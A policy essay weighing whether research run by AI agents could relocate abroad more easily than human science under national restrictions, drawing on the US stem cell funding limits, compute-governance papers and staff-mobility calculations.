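# Would research run by AI agents relocate more easily than research done by scientists?

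## What it means for research to move, and what a laboratory has to take with it

Research flight is the movement of research to another country because of a restriction at home. Opponents of a restriction often predict it, arguing that someone will do the work where the law allows. BioEdge's *ARE STEM CELL SCIENTISTS MIGRATING?* describes the fear of losing scientists to freer countries as one of the most persuasive arguments that supporters of embryonic stem cell research had. A common reply is that past restrictions drove little research away, because scientists are reluctant to emigrate. That reply is based on the assumption that a laboratory's output depends mainly on its scientists. This is true of a laboratory staffed by people, but it may not be true of AI-run research, in which AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster)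 do most of the work of designing, running and analysing experiments, while people set goals or supervise.

Two American lawmakers made the question concrete in September 2026 by proposing limits on AI development. On September 3, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). At the end of the month, Representative Ro Khanna followed with a plan for a Human Control Over AI Act. According to his summary to CNBC, relayed by Stan (2026) in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, the act would make models that recursively improve themselves illegal until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity.

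Suppose Congress passed Khanna's bill, and the agency interpreted it to cover a company's use of agents to build their own successors. A frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models) has many such agents working in California. Its executives can stop the project, or they can ask whether it could continue in a country with no such law. The executives make this decision. Whether an AI system might copy itself abroad without being told to is a separate problem.

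### Four meanings of moving abroad

People who warn that research will move abroad may mean that scientists will emigrate. Roger Pedersen, a leading American stem cell researcher, was about to leave San Francisco for the University of Cambridge when *Scientists Worry About Bush Stem Cell Policy* reported his complaint that President Bush's rules would hold the country back. If the Californian developer's research moved this way, its researchers would have to accept transfers, sell houses and apply for visas.

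A firm can instead change its legal seat, the country where it is registered, while its offices and staff stay where they are. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) mentions the precedent of Ireland, whose low corporate tax rates drew multinational companies to make it their legal home. But a new seat is weak protection against a criminal ban. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would impose up to 20 years in prison on any person who violates or circumvents its prohibitions, so engineers who kept working in California would probably face the same risk of prosecution under an Irish employer as under an American one.

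The developer could also keep its people, offices and legal seat in California and send only the workload, a computing job such as a training run, to a data centre abroad. The large cloud companies already have data centres in many jurisdictions, as Heim and colleagues point out, and customers use them remotely. The home government may still have some control over the job, because a company from its own country may operate the foreign data centre. The United States, for example, passed the CLOUD Act in 2018 after running into limits on its access to data that American providers stored overseas.

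Restrictions can also displace research without anyone relocating, as foreign rivals expand the restricted work or people at home switch to other work. Investors and new graduates who would have gone to the Californian developer might go to its competitors. Both bills contain provisions aimed at development abroad. Khanna's bill calls for the administration to use binding international agreements and selective export limits to discourage rival states, especially China, from building dangerous systems. Sanders and Casar want American policy to work against superintelligence "anywhere in the world".

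The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes causing the domestic kind of displacement deliberately. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development. The institute's version of pacing includes thresholds for dangerous automated research, past which companies would have incentives to shift computing power and talent to safety work or to getting existing AI into wider use.

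Emigration is the only one of these outcomes that requires a scientist to relocate. A restriction can also lead a laboratory to change its legal seat or send work abroad, or it can strengthen a foreign rival, without any researcher moving. A count of emigrating scientists would miss these effects. Stem cell research was less able to move without its scientists, because cells cannot be sent over a network. A biologist could commission an experiment in another country, but somebody there had to perform it.

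### What a laboratory needs

How hard it is to move a laboratory depends on what it has to take along or find on arrival: people, know-how, equipment, money, data and legal permission. A stem cell laboratory is a useful comparison, because the argument about reluctant scientists draws on that field.

A biology laboratory that moves has to take its biologists and technicians, who do the experiments by hand. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. Software can in principle take over any of these stages, and the paper uses "automation" for everything from a model that suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that do the whole job. Companies are somewhere in between. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays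 for every human workday, according to Fortune (2026). Agents need no visas, and Chan and colleagues note that many copies of an automated researcher could run in parallel as long as there is computing power for them, so a developer with a model and machines at a foreign site could fill it with copies on the first day.

A laboratory also has to take its know-how. Part of what a biologist knows is manual skill that nobody has managed to write down, so it moves with the biologist. In an AI laboratory, much of the know-how is already in files that can be copied. Source code records the training methods, and the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, hold what the training produced. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) contrasts weights with nuclear weapon designs. A design has often not been enough for a country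 to build a bomb, whereas someone with moderate machine learning skill and a copy of the weights has a working model without doing the enormous computation needed to train it. Some know-how is still in people's heads. Chan and colleagues describe monitoring a large training run as relying on heuristics and interventions made on the fly.

A developer can also copy model weights abroad and keep the originals, whereas a laboratory loses a biologist who moves away. Sastry and colleagues call data, algorithms and trained models non-rivalrous, meaning that one party's use of them doesn't reduce another's. The Californian developer could therefore obey the ban at home, keep serving its American customers, and resume the forbidden work abroad with copies of the same files.

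Equipment is harder to relocate for an AI laboratory than for a stem cell laboratory. A stem cell laboratory runs on incubators, microscopes and freezers, which a well-funded university anywhere can buy. An AI laboratory runs on compute, meaning the chips that train and run AI models and the data centres and power that support them. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that companies trained advanced models in data centres housing tens of thousands of specialised chips, and that the technology of the time required those chips to be in one place. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* estimates that a departing frontier company would have to move millions of chips. The company could instead rent chips that are already abroad, if enough of them exist and their owners are free to lease them. Running a trained model takes much less compute than training it, as Sastry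 and colleagues note, so a modest foreign cluster could run some agents well before it was large enough to train their successors, although the agents' experiments would need chips too.

The American stem cell restriction worked by limiting federal funding, and scientists can rarely take a public grant abroad. AI developers rely on investment and revenue, which cross borders more easily, but they need far more money. Sastry and colleagues estimated that renting enough compute for a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a threshold in the 2023 US executive order on AI, would cost at least $100 million. Their own assumptions give a higher figure, about $520 million. They assume a chip that can perform 990 trillion operations a second, achieves 30% of that in practice and rents for $5.60 an hour. The $100 million figure fits a run a fifth as large, which is the size they give for GPT-4,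 OpenAI's 2023 model.

Data are easy to move in either field because measurements and training text can be copied at almost no cost. AI developers also increasingly generate training data with models. Law can make data harder to move. Heim and colleagues recount how the European Court of Justice overturned two successive arrangements for transferring personal data from the European Union to the United States. A stem cell laboratory also depends on donated human material, which digital data cannot replace.

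That leaves legal permission, the input whose absence at home prompts the move. *Scientists seek passports to freer environments*, in The Scientist, reported that British policymakers had already decided to let scientists use human embryonic material while the Bush administration was still delaying its policy. An American biologist with a job offer and a passport could get that permission by moving to Britain, and didn't need the American government's approval to leave. An AI developer might also find permission in another country but still need its own government's approval to move there, because advanced chips fall under American export controls.

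### Regulatory flight in the literature on compute

Two of the 2024 papers already cited are about compute governance, the regulation of AI through the hardware it needs, and both discuss "regulatory flight". Sastry and colleagues use the term for cases in which activities move to less heavily regulated jurisdictions, and say that some compute rules can induce it. They give two examples. American export controls on chips, they write, give others a reason to create an advanced chip supply chain without American inputs. This stretches the definition, because the effect is displacement and nothing moves. The other example is closer to a moving workload, since customers may prefer the compute providers that are least able to monitor them. Sastry and colleagues suggest that ways to detect black-market AI chips in smaller countries may matter, but otherwise leave open which measures flight would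 undermine most and how governments could make it less likely.

Heim and colleagues distinguish companies that relocate their businesses from companies that move only their workloads. They expect that regulation by one country alone would give compute providers and their customers a reason to shift to places with lighter rules, and would push malicious actors and high-risk projects towards places with less scrutiny. Data centres are already so widespread, and so easy to use remotely, that the global market could perhaps rearrange itself without much trouble. Some governments might even advertise light regulation to attract investment. Heim and colleagues favour international harmonisation, possibly through a club of countries that makes access to the best chips conditional on joining, but they do not explore the legal side in detail.

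They also ask for measurements that nobody had supplied. One is the elasticity of the global markets for compute and AI, roughly how much business would shift to other countries as rules at home grew more burdensome. Another is how far companies would go to avoid oversight. Without such figures, a government can know that business could move abroad but have little idea how much to expect. Both passages concern firms, customers and workloads, and neither covers what changes when agents do the research that a firm's scientists used to do.

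### Three views

One view is that restrictions drive little research abroad because scientists rarely emigrate. The essay *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* adds that innovation needs things like an educated population, the rule of law and available capital, and that countries that flout international norms typically fail to attract innovation.

Another view is that AI-run research could relocate easily, since weights are files, compute can be rented in many countries and only a small staff would have to move. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) argues for federal safety rules on behalf of OpenAI and states part of this premise: "Models, research, and technical expertise move globally". Lehane also warns that a badly designed framework could drive innovation overseas.

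The remaining view is that chips and governments keep AI research where it is, whatever a company's managers want. Redwood Research argues that a developer seeking full independence from the US government would have to take its chips, employees, money and intellectual property with it, and that the president could use existing law to stop it from leaving.

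## The view that scientists rarely emigrate, so restrictions drive little research abroad

The main evidence for this view comes from the United States after August 2001, when President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells. This restriction seemed more likely than most to drive scientists out, because the field was new and promising, most of its researchers disagreed with the policy, and Britain was recruiting. Prominent scientists predicted an exodus. A few researchers did leave, but later studies found no large-scale emigration, and within about six years American output had roughly returned to the level it would have reached without the restriction.

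### What the policy restricted

Embryonic stem cells can turn into any of the body's more than 200 cell types. Scientists take them from embryos a few days old, a step called derivation, which usually destroys the embryo. They then grow the cells as a line that many laboratories can share. Congress had forbidden federal spending on research that destroys embryos since the mid-1990s, so when James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin derived the first human lines in 1998, the biotechnology company Geron paid for the work. According to Levine (2006), in *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research*, guidelines issued under President Clinton in August 2000 would have let federal grants pay for research on lines that others had derived with private money. But in April 2001, days before it was due to review the first applications, the National Institutes of Health, the main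 federal funder of biomedical research, cancelled the meeting to await the new administration's decision.

Bush announced that decision on August 9. Federal grants could pay for research on lines that already existed, but not for deriving new lines or experimenting on lines derived after that day. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) points out that the policy did not restrict private, state or local money. In most states, scientists could therefore still legally derive new lines with non-federal money. A few states, including Louisiana and South Dakota, restricted embryo research themselves.

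The limits still hindered research, because the federal government paid for most basic biomedical research at universities. Bush had said that more than 60 lines would qualify. Five years later, according to Levine, the approved list had only 21, and scientists had derived all of them on mouse cells, an outdated technique that made medical use harder. Laboratories with federal grants also had to keep unapproved work apart from anything bought with federal money. In Capitol Weekly's *Study sees stem-cell gold rush*, Arnold Kriegstein, who directed the stem cell institute at the University of California, San Francisco, said that accounting for every expense in shared facilities would be "a nightmare", so the institute was developing new ones.

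### The exodus that scientists predicted

Roger Pedersen announced his move from San Francisco to Cambridge about three weeks before Bush's speech. According to Times Higher Education's *US fears brain drain to UK* (2001), he wanted to continue his research "with public support", and in April he had had to suspend privately funded work at his campus to derive new stem cell lines. Britain's Medical Research Council fast-tracked a grant for him under a scheme that offered leading foreign researchers up to £1 million without a detailed proposal. Another stem cell researcher had moved from Harvard to Oxford, and the council said that several more had approached it. Lawrence Goldstein of the University of California, San Diego, thought an exodus could happen if the federal government stayed out of the field for years while promising data came in from Britain.

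Pedersen became the standard example of a scientist driven abroad by restrictions, but he had decided to go before the policy existed. Levine gives political uncertainty as a key reason. Pedersen's case suggests that the threat of a restriction can be enough to make a scientist leave, even where private funding is legal. It is a poor guide to what most of his colleagues would do, since few of them had a Cambridge post and a fast-tracked grant waiting.

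### What stem cell scientists said about moving

Aaron Levine, then a doctoral student at Princeton, set out to replace such anecdotes with data. In September and October 2005 he surveyed 1,033 stem cell scientists at American universities and non-profit institutes, and received 365 usable responses. In January 2006 he put similar questions to members of a biochemists' society and a physiologists' society, and used the 1,029 responses from people who did not work with stem cells as a comparison.

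Among principal investigators, the scientists who run laboratories, 34% of the stem cell group said they were likely to leave their institution within three or four years, compared with 21% of the comparison group. Levine counted an answer of six or more on a ten-point scale as "likely". Among stem cell scientists, working in a state that restricted the research was associated with an answer about 1.1 points higher, after he adjusted for age, tenure and other characteristics.

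Scientists who leave an institution may stay in the same country. Levine reports that 21% of postdoctoral researchers and graduate students in the stem cell group would have preferred to move to another country, compared with 7% in the comparison group. He attributes the gap to the larger number of foreign scientists in stem cell research, many of whom would have been returning home.

Levine published the answers about job offers in a letter to Nature Biotechnology, which California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006) quotes. Stem cell principal investigators were 1.6 times more likely than other researchers to have received an offer in the past year, and 5.3 times more likely to have received one from abroad. An estimated 12% had offers both at home and abroad, and Levine presumed they were considering leaving. Nearly 34% of the offers to stem cell scientists were for jobs in California,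 where voters had approved $3 billion for the field in November 2004, compared with 11% of the offers to other researchers.

Job offers are better evidence of demand for scientists than of their willingness to move. The surveys also missed anyone who had already emigrated, because Levine sent them only to people working in the United States. He concluded that California had helped prevent emigration. "Given a choice, most scientists would prefer to stay in the country," he told Capitol Weekly.

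Within the United States, stem cell scientists were willing to move for funding and supportive laws. Levine (2007), in *State Stem Cell Policies and the Geographic Preferences*, asked stem cell scientists and other biomedical scientists to name the three states where they would most like to work. Five states with supportive policies made up 66% of the choices of scientists who used human embryonic stem cells or expected to, and 32% of the choices of the other biomedical scientists. In the 2006 paper, he also asked how interested stem cell scientists would be in New Jersey if the state spent $380 million on new facilities and grants. Their average interest rose from 3.0 to 6.9 on a ten-point scale. Levine calls this group's mobility relatively high, but he measured offers and intentions, and the strongest results concern moves between American states.

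### Where they went

Journals print the address of each author's institution, so researchers' moves can be traced through their papers. Addresses in MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical papers, show no clear wave of departures after 2001. Among embryonic stem cell researchers who moved to another city, the share going abroad rose in 2003, but the rise was too small to rule out chance and soon reversed. The evidence that California attracted these researchers is clearer. Of those who moved from a city outside California, about 5% went there in 2003 and 12% in 2006, after which the share fell back to around 7%, the usual level for life scientists. Embryonic stem cell researchers already in California became less likely to leave.

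Scientists' moves can be traced through the addresses on their papers only if they publish both before and after moving, and few move in any one year. Although an exodus would have been hard to miss, a modest rise in emigration could go unnoticed.

### What happened to the research

Furman, Murray and Stern measured research output by counting the later papers that cited any of 16 papers on human embryonic stem cells, which the National Institutes of Health had listed as seminal in June 2001. They reasoned that new work in the field would almost have to cite at least one of the 16. They assigned each citing paper to a country by the address of its reprint author, the one who handles requests for copies. They did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a method of silencing genes. Scientists in the United States had pioneered both fields in 1998, but no comparable policy applied to RNA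 interference.

In simplified form, their estimate is a ratio of ratios:

(growth in US citations ÷ growth in foreign citations, for stem cell papers) ÷ (the same ratio for RNA interference papers)

Suppose that US citations to the stem cell papers doubled while foreign ones quadrupled, and that citations to the RNA interference papers tripled in both places. The result would be 0.5, meaning American stem cell output was half what the comparison predicts. The full model also adjusts for the calendar year, the age of each paper and differences in how many citations each paper attracts.

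Furman and colleagues put the overall shortfall at 35 to 40%. It was nearly 59% in 2002 and 2003 and 29% from 2004 to 2007, though they could no longer detect one in 2007 alone. Output was already down by 51% in 2001, but the policy can't explain much of that drop, because Bush announced it that August and a project takes six months to a year to reach print. Furman and colleagues point instead to uncertainty about funding around the presidential election.

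The richest universities recovered best. Output at 25 leading American universities averaged about 33% below the expected level but returned almost to normal after 2003. Other American institutions averaged a 46% shortfall and recovered only partly. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had about $50 million from donors by 2006. State money came too late to start the recovery. New Jersey made the first state grants, worth $5 million, in December 2005, and lawsuits held up California's first $12.1 million until April 2006.

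Some American scientists probably switched to related work. When Furman and colleagues compared human embryonic stem cell research with research on adult and animal stem cells, the embryonic work lagged only in 2002 and 2003. They distrust this comparison because a laboratory could easily switch between the two kinds of cell. If many did, the restriction moved research to other cells within the country.

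Other researchers counted papers and disagreed about whether the United States had fallen behind. Owen-Smith and McCormick (2006), in *An international gap in human ES cell research*, identified 132 papers published by the end of 2004 that used or derived human embryonic stem cells. They found a significant gap between American and foreign output after 2002, and warned that the field's centre could shift abroad and draw scientists with it. However, 21 of the 50 institutions that published their first such paper in 2004 were American, and Owen-Smith and McCormick saw no difference between countries in the rate at which new teams entered the field.

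*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) examined 1,847 papers published up to 2010. The American share was 34%, the same as in RNA interference, and the paper concluded that after an early lag the policy had no significant effect on the country's total. The policy had a larger effect on where in the country the research was done. From about 2007, papers multiplied in the states that had funded the field early and declined in the states that never funded it. *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* (Löser, Kobold and colleagues, 2012) also found that the American contribution stayed high throughout the decade.

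Timing explains some of the disagreement, since Owen-Smith and McCormick's data end a year after the low point that Furman and colleagues found. Which papers researchers count also matters. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields*, note that American performance appears to decline when researchers count papers citing Thomson's 1998 article, but to hold up when they count papers that derive or use the cells.

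Moon and Cho then looked separately at derivation, the work that Bush had cut off from federal money. They sorted 993 papers from 1998 to 2008 by subject. From 1998–2001 to 2002–2005, the American share of derivation research fell from 25% to 13.9%, while the American share of research on how the cells specialise rose from 25% to 31.6%. Britain and China each gained 16.7 percentage points in derivation. Only 94 of the papers were about derivation, so a few papers could change these percentages substantially, but the pattern suggests that the restricted work grew abroad. This growth doesn't show in totals for the whole field, because most stem cell research could continue on the approved lines.

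The American case also involved a fairly mild restriction. Scientists in a country that outlaws the research cannot turn to private donors, so the American recovery is weak evidence about what follows a ban. Vakili and colleagues classed ten countries, including Germany and Japan, as constrained by law or prevailing norms. Together these countries produced 11% of the papers on human embryonic stem cells, compared with 28% of those on other stem cells over the same years and 25% of those on RNA interference.

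### How work crossed borders without the scientists

American scientists could also keep working on new cell lines by finding a partner in a country that allowed and funded the research. Furman and colleagues describe a division of labour in which the embryonic stem cell work took place abroad and the American laboratory did complementary work. Their data fit this account, since papers with only American authors declined markedly after the policy, while those written with foreign colleagues dipped in 2001 and then showed no effect.

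Vakili and colleagues found that almost 30% of American papers on human embryonic stem cells had a foreign co-author. From 2002 to 2010, American scientists in the field worked with partners in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with partners in constrained ones, compared with 1.5 times as often in the comparison fields. Vakili and colleagues suggest that collaboration may have been a hedge against the restrictions at home. But permissive countries also published nearly five times as many embryonic stem cell papers as constrained ones, compared with about 1.5 times as many in the other fields, so Americans may simply have found partners where the field was active.

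The evidence is more telling for derivation, which Vakili and colleagues describe as a particularly active area of international collaboration for Americans. Owen-Smith and McCormick found only 19 papers in which researchers derived or used lines without federal approval, and much of that research was done abroad or in an international partnership.

The American recovery that Furman and colleagues found probably includes papers from these partnerships for which a foreign laboratory did the restricted experiments, because they counted a paper as American if its reprint author worked in the United States. In such cases, part of the research moved abroad even though no scientist emigrated.

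Research also shifted abroad as foreign laboratories expanded independently. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which several people called regenerative medicine a strategic field to enter because the United States and some other countries were reluctant to pursue embryonic stem cell research.

### Why scientists stay

A laboratory head who moves loses colleagues and equipment that may have taken years to assemble. Levine asked stem cell scientists to rate eight considerations in a decision to move, and they gave the highest average scores to the strength of the collaborator network and the quality of the facilities. Nearly 37% of principal investigators chose collaborators as the most important factor, while 15% chose state funding for stem cell research. Among their junior colleagues, 35% chose the availability of tenure. Scientists who already had tenure,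 and those over 55, were less likely to expect to move.

The list in Levine's survey covered only factors that a state government might influence. It left out family, though some respondents wrote it in, so the survey doesn't measure how much a partner's job or a child's school matters compared with fewer restrictions on research.

Scientists also had few places to move to in 2001, because only a small number of groups abroad, in countries such as Israel, Australia and Britain, had the expertise to isolate human embryonic stem cells and keep them alive. Furman and colleagues add that even enthusiastic foreign governments offered far less money than was available in the United States. *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* found that permissive rules made a country more attractive, but that China's appeal to scientists in the United States was largely limited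 to members of the Chinese diaspora.

Many American scientists could also continue their work in the United States with approved lines or private money, so reluctance to emigrate may not explain the outcome.

People at the start of their careers have less to leave behind, and where they settle can change quickly. In *Building a Wall Around Science*, Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) studied scientists' movements as relations between the United States and China worsened from 2016. They used CVs that scientists had posted on ORCID, a public register of researchers, and inferred ethnicity from names. Compared with a control group, ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programmes after 2016, and those who did enrol became 4% less likely to stay in the country after graduating. Many chose other English-speaking countries.

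The shift began before the most concrete government measures, such as the 2018 visa restrictions, and also affected people those measures didn't target. Flynn and colleagues therefore attribute it mainly to perceived hostility. Politics clearly affected where scientists went, although perceived hostility is a different pressure from a restriction on one line of research. Much of the response came from students who never arrived.

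### Intentions and departures since 2025

Recent cuts to American science let us again compare what scientists say about emigrating with what they do. In 2025 the National Science Foundation terminated about $1 billion in grants, and the National Institutes of Health cancelled more than $1.8 billion. Scientific American's *Dozens of countries are trying to lure U.S. scientists abroad* reports that three quarters of the American researchers who answered a Nature poll in March 2025 were thinking of moving abroad. Of the 1,030 postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students who responded, 803 were thinking of doing so.

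The poll is a poor basis for predicting departures. People who are worried about their jobs have more reason to answer, and people can consider a move without committing to it. About 1,200 respondents were considering one, or 0.06% of the roughly two million researchers in the United States in 2022.

Foreign governments have nevertheless committed substantial money to recruitment. Canada is investing more than $1 billion to attract foreign scientists and bring Canadians home. European countries have sped up visas and residence permits. But the pilot of the main European Union programme, Choose Europe for Science, will fund only hundreds of researchers, who may come from any country. Dozens of researchers moved to France after one high-profile recruitment drive, according to a February 2026 Nature headline included in the Association of American Universities' *Resources on American Researchers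 Leaving the United States* (2026). Scientific American describes individual moves but gives no total for departures.

One of the people it profiles is Kenneth Long, an American physicist who moved to France in February 2026 with money from the country's national research centre. Long had already spent much of a postdoctoral position at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology working at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, so emigrating brought him closer to the equipment he was already using. The move also came with funds to hire a student and a postdoctoral researcher.

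Most American scientists would find it harder to emigrate. Finnish employers had struggled to recruit them because they couldn't match American salaries, and the Association of American Universities lists a May 2025 report that high visa costs might deter scholars from moving to Britain. By early 2026, more than 10,000 people with doctorates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics had lost or left their jobs because of cuts to the federal workforce. Recruitment programmes with places for hundreds could take only a small fraction of them.

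## The view that AI-run research could leave easily

A recruitment programme with a few hundred places might have room for everyone an AI laboratory needs to bring. If agents do most of the research, a country that wants the laboratory has to attract only the people who direct them. The argument for easy relocation goes like this:

1. Agents do most of the research, and an agent can work in any country. It needs no visa and has no family to uproot.
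2. One copy of the model weights gives a foreign site as many researchers as its compute can run.
3. The laboratory still needs some people, but only a few, and the developer can pay them to move or hire others who already live abroad.
4. Scientists' reluctance to emigrate therefore does little to keep AI-run research in a country that restricts it.

Even if all four statements are true, the Californian developer might be unable to leave, because it also needs chips, money and its government's permission. The argument rules out only one obstacle, the one that the usual reply about stem cell scientists relies on.

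### Who has argued this

No single author seems to have made the whole argument. Its parts come from people who mostly had another subject in mind.

The earliest version of this view concerns uploads rather than AI agents. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagined that engineers could scan a human brain and run a working model of it, an "upload", on a computer. Uploads could travel "long distances by ordinary communication lines". A copy of a trained worker would be ready to start at once, so the number of workers could grow as fast as factories could build the hardware and investors would fund it. Hanson also expected that, without a world government or strong agreements between countries, some country would develop uploads even if others banned them, so bans would only delay the change. This is a prediction of displacement, since the work could go ahead in one country without anyone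 moving there from a country with a ban.

Hanson also saw a danger in sending minds as data. Pirates who stole a single copy of an upload could make millions of enslaved duplicates, so an upload might be wary of travelling that way. AI developers face a similar commercial risk. Weights on a foreign server are only as secure as the server, and a developer can't take back a stolen copy. A company might therefore hesitate to send its most valuable file to a country where it would willingly send an employee.

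The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, applied the point about copying to AI workers. Quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025), he says that people think too much about how clever each model will be and overlook the advantages of being digital. AI workers "can be copied, distilled, merged, scaled, and evolved at unprecedented speed". (Distilling a model means training another, usually smaller, model to imitate it.) Patel was explaining why a fully automated company might outgrow its rivals, but the same properties would let such a company open a branch abroad without recruiting anyone there.

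At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the historian Yuval Noah Harari described AI systems as immigrants that travel "at the speed of light without any need of visas", according to The Christian Post's *Historian Yuval Harari warns AI will take over religion, law and jobs* (2026). Harari gave the examples of AI doctors, teachers and border guards, and was worried about the countries where they arrive. The argument about research flight is about the countries that AI systems leave.

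An essay written for a 2023 online debate about pausing AI came closer to predicting research flight. Its author, who opposed a pause, expected illegal laboratories to appear in the countries that paused and to train their models remotely on hardware in countries that hadn't. The least cautious researchers would join companies based in those other countries, possibly without leaving home, and governments outside the pause would try to attract AI investment. In this account people still do the research, and they can avoid emigrating by working remotely. The full argument that AI-run research could leave easily is close to this one, but with agents replacing most of the remote workers.

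*When AI builds itself*, published by the frontier developer Anthropic, supports the premise that AI-run research would need few people. In it, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of one with 1,000. They expect 100 people to match organisations of 10,000 or even 100,000 if AI development becomes largely automated while people still choose the research directions.

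These are forecasts of output per person, and a company can use higher output to do more research with the same staff. The argument for easy relocation depends on how many employees a company could do without. OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays to each human workday, which Fortune reported, doesn't measure that either.

### How long it takes to copy a laboratory

The weights of a model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fill one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A 10-gigabit line, which a business can lease, carries 10 billion bits a second, so sending the weights takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

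Real models are of similar size. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. R1 has 671 billion parameters, most of them stored at one byte each, so it takes up about 0.7 terabytes and would transfer in about nine minutes. Frontier developers generally keep the sizes of their best models secret, but even a model of ten trillion parameters would take only a little over two hours. These times assume that nothing else is using the line, but even at a tenth of full speed, the trillion-parameter model would arrive within a few hours.

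With the weights and some chips, the foreign site can run the model, but to continue the research it also needs the developer's code, data and records of past experiments. The code is small, and even if it came to 100 gigabytes, sending it over the same line would take 80 seconds. A training set of 15 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read), stored at four bytes each, is 60 terabytes and would take about 13 hours.

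The experimental records could be the largest item, because they may include models saved partway through training as well as results and notes. A petabyte (1,000 terabytes) of records would take a little over nine days to copy. A developer could shorten this by leaving most of the saved models behind, or could start copying while Congress was still debating the bill.

The records matter because the weights don't contain everything the laboratory has learned. An agent at the new site might repeat an experiment that failed in California two years earlier unless it can find the result. New human employees would need months to read a large laboratory's files, whereas agents can search them on the first day. But agents can only find results that staff wrote down, and people often keep poor notes on ideas that didn't work.

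After the copy arrives, each additional researcher costs only the compute it uses. Favaro and Clark describe a project in which agents worked on an open problem in AI safety for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 an hour. The project was small in scale, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells. An agent testing ideas on frontier models would use far more compute, but its cost would still depend on the price of chips and electricity at the new site, and a developer wouldn't have to persuade it to move.

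### Moving the people who remain

The remaining staff do have to be persuaded, and a simple calculation shows why their number matters. Suppose that each employee would emigrate with probability 0.2 and that each decides independently of the others. The chance that at least *m* of *n* employees would go is then:

P = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × 0.2<sup>*k*</sup> × 0.8<sup>*n*−*k*</sup>, summed from *k* = *m* to *k* = *n*

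Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. The 0.2 is only an illustration, though it is close to the 21% of junior stem cell scientists in Levine's survey who would have preferred to move to another country.

A human-staffed laboratory might have 2,000 employees and need at least 1,000 of them to function abroad. On average 400 would agree to go, and the number would rarely differ from 400 by more than about 50. The chance of reaching 1,000 is less than one in 10<sup>190</sup>. An AI-run laboratory might have 50 employees and need ten of them. On average ten would agree to go, and the chance of getting at least ten is about 56%.

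The smaller laboratory does better mainly because it needs only a fifth of its staff, the same proportion that is willing to go, whereas the large laboratory needs half. If the laboratory of 50 also needed half, its chance would fall to about two in a million. If the laboratory of 2,000 needed only 400 people, its chance would be about 51%. So agents make relocation easier if they let a laboratory leave most of its people behind. A developer that dismissed 1,950 employees and depended on nearly all of the other 50 would be no easier to move.

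Small changes in willingness also have a large effect on the laboratory that needs ten of its 50 employees to move. If each employee would go with probability 0.1, the chance that the laboratory moves is about 2%. At 0.3, it is 96%. The laboratory that needs 1,000 of its 2,000 employees has practically no chance of moving at either probability.

Money could produce such a change. Paying ten people $10 million each to emigrate would cost $100 million, the lower of the two earlier estimates for renting the compute for one large training run. Paying 1,000 people the same amount would cost $10 billion. Hiring abroad would also help. If the developer could fill five of the ten posts with people already living in the new country, only five of its 50 employees would need to move, and the chance that enough of them would agree would rise to about 98%.

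Redwood Research doubts that a frontier company could leave the United States, but the essay's author agreed in a discussion with readers that American staff probably could. One reader had cited Mistral, a French developer founded by people from Meta and Google DeepMind, as a foreign company that already recruits from American laboratories without objection from the government. The author replied that a mass exodus would be more likely than this trickle to provoke a political response. A move by ten people would look more like the trickle, unless they were among the best-known researchers in the field.

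The calculation also assumes that employees are interchangeable, so any ten of the 50 will do. If the laboratory needs ten particular people, the chance that all of them agree is 0.2<sup>10</sup>, or about one in ten million. The truth is probably somewhere between these cases. Many engineers might be able to restart a failed training job, but a laboratory may have only two or three people whose judgement about which experiments to run is good enough to justify moving abroad to work with them.

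The weakest assumption is that researchers decide independently whether to move. They often work in teams and may follow a leader they trust. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. They wouldn't have had to leave the country, so this is better evidence that staff act together than that they would emigrate.

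In the extreme case, everyone follows a single leader, who has a 20% chance of moving, so both laboratories also have a 20% chance. This is an enormous increase for the laboratory with 2,000 employees and a fall from 56% for the one with 50. In a less extreme case, the large laboratory has 20 teams of 100, and each team moves or stays as a unit. The laboratory needs at least ten teams to move, and the chance of that is about 0.3%. A human-staffed laboratory could therefore move if a few leaders took their teams with them, and the AI-run laboratory has a smaller advantage than in the first calculation.

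Roger Pedersen's move to Cambridge did not set off a chain of departures among stem cell scientists. They worked under different laboratory heads at many universities, so no single departure could take much of the field with it. AI research is concentrated in a few companies, so one management team's decision affects a much larger share of the field.

### Industry warnings that the work will go elsewhere

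AI companies have warned for several years that regulation will send business abroad. Most of these warnings do not predict that laboratories would relocate, though they are sometimes taken as evidence that they would.

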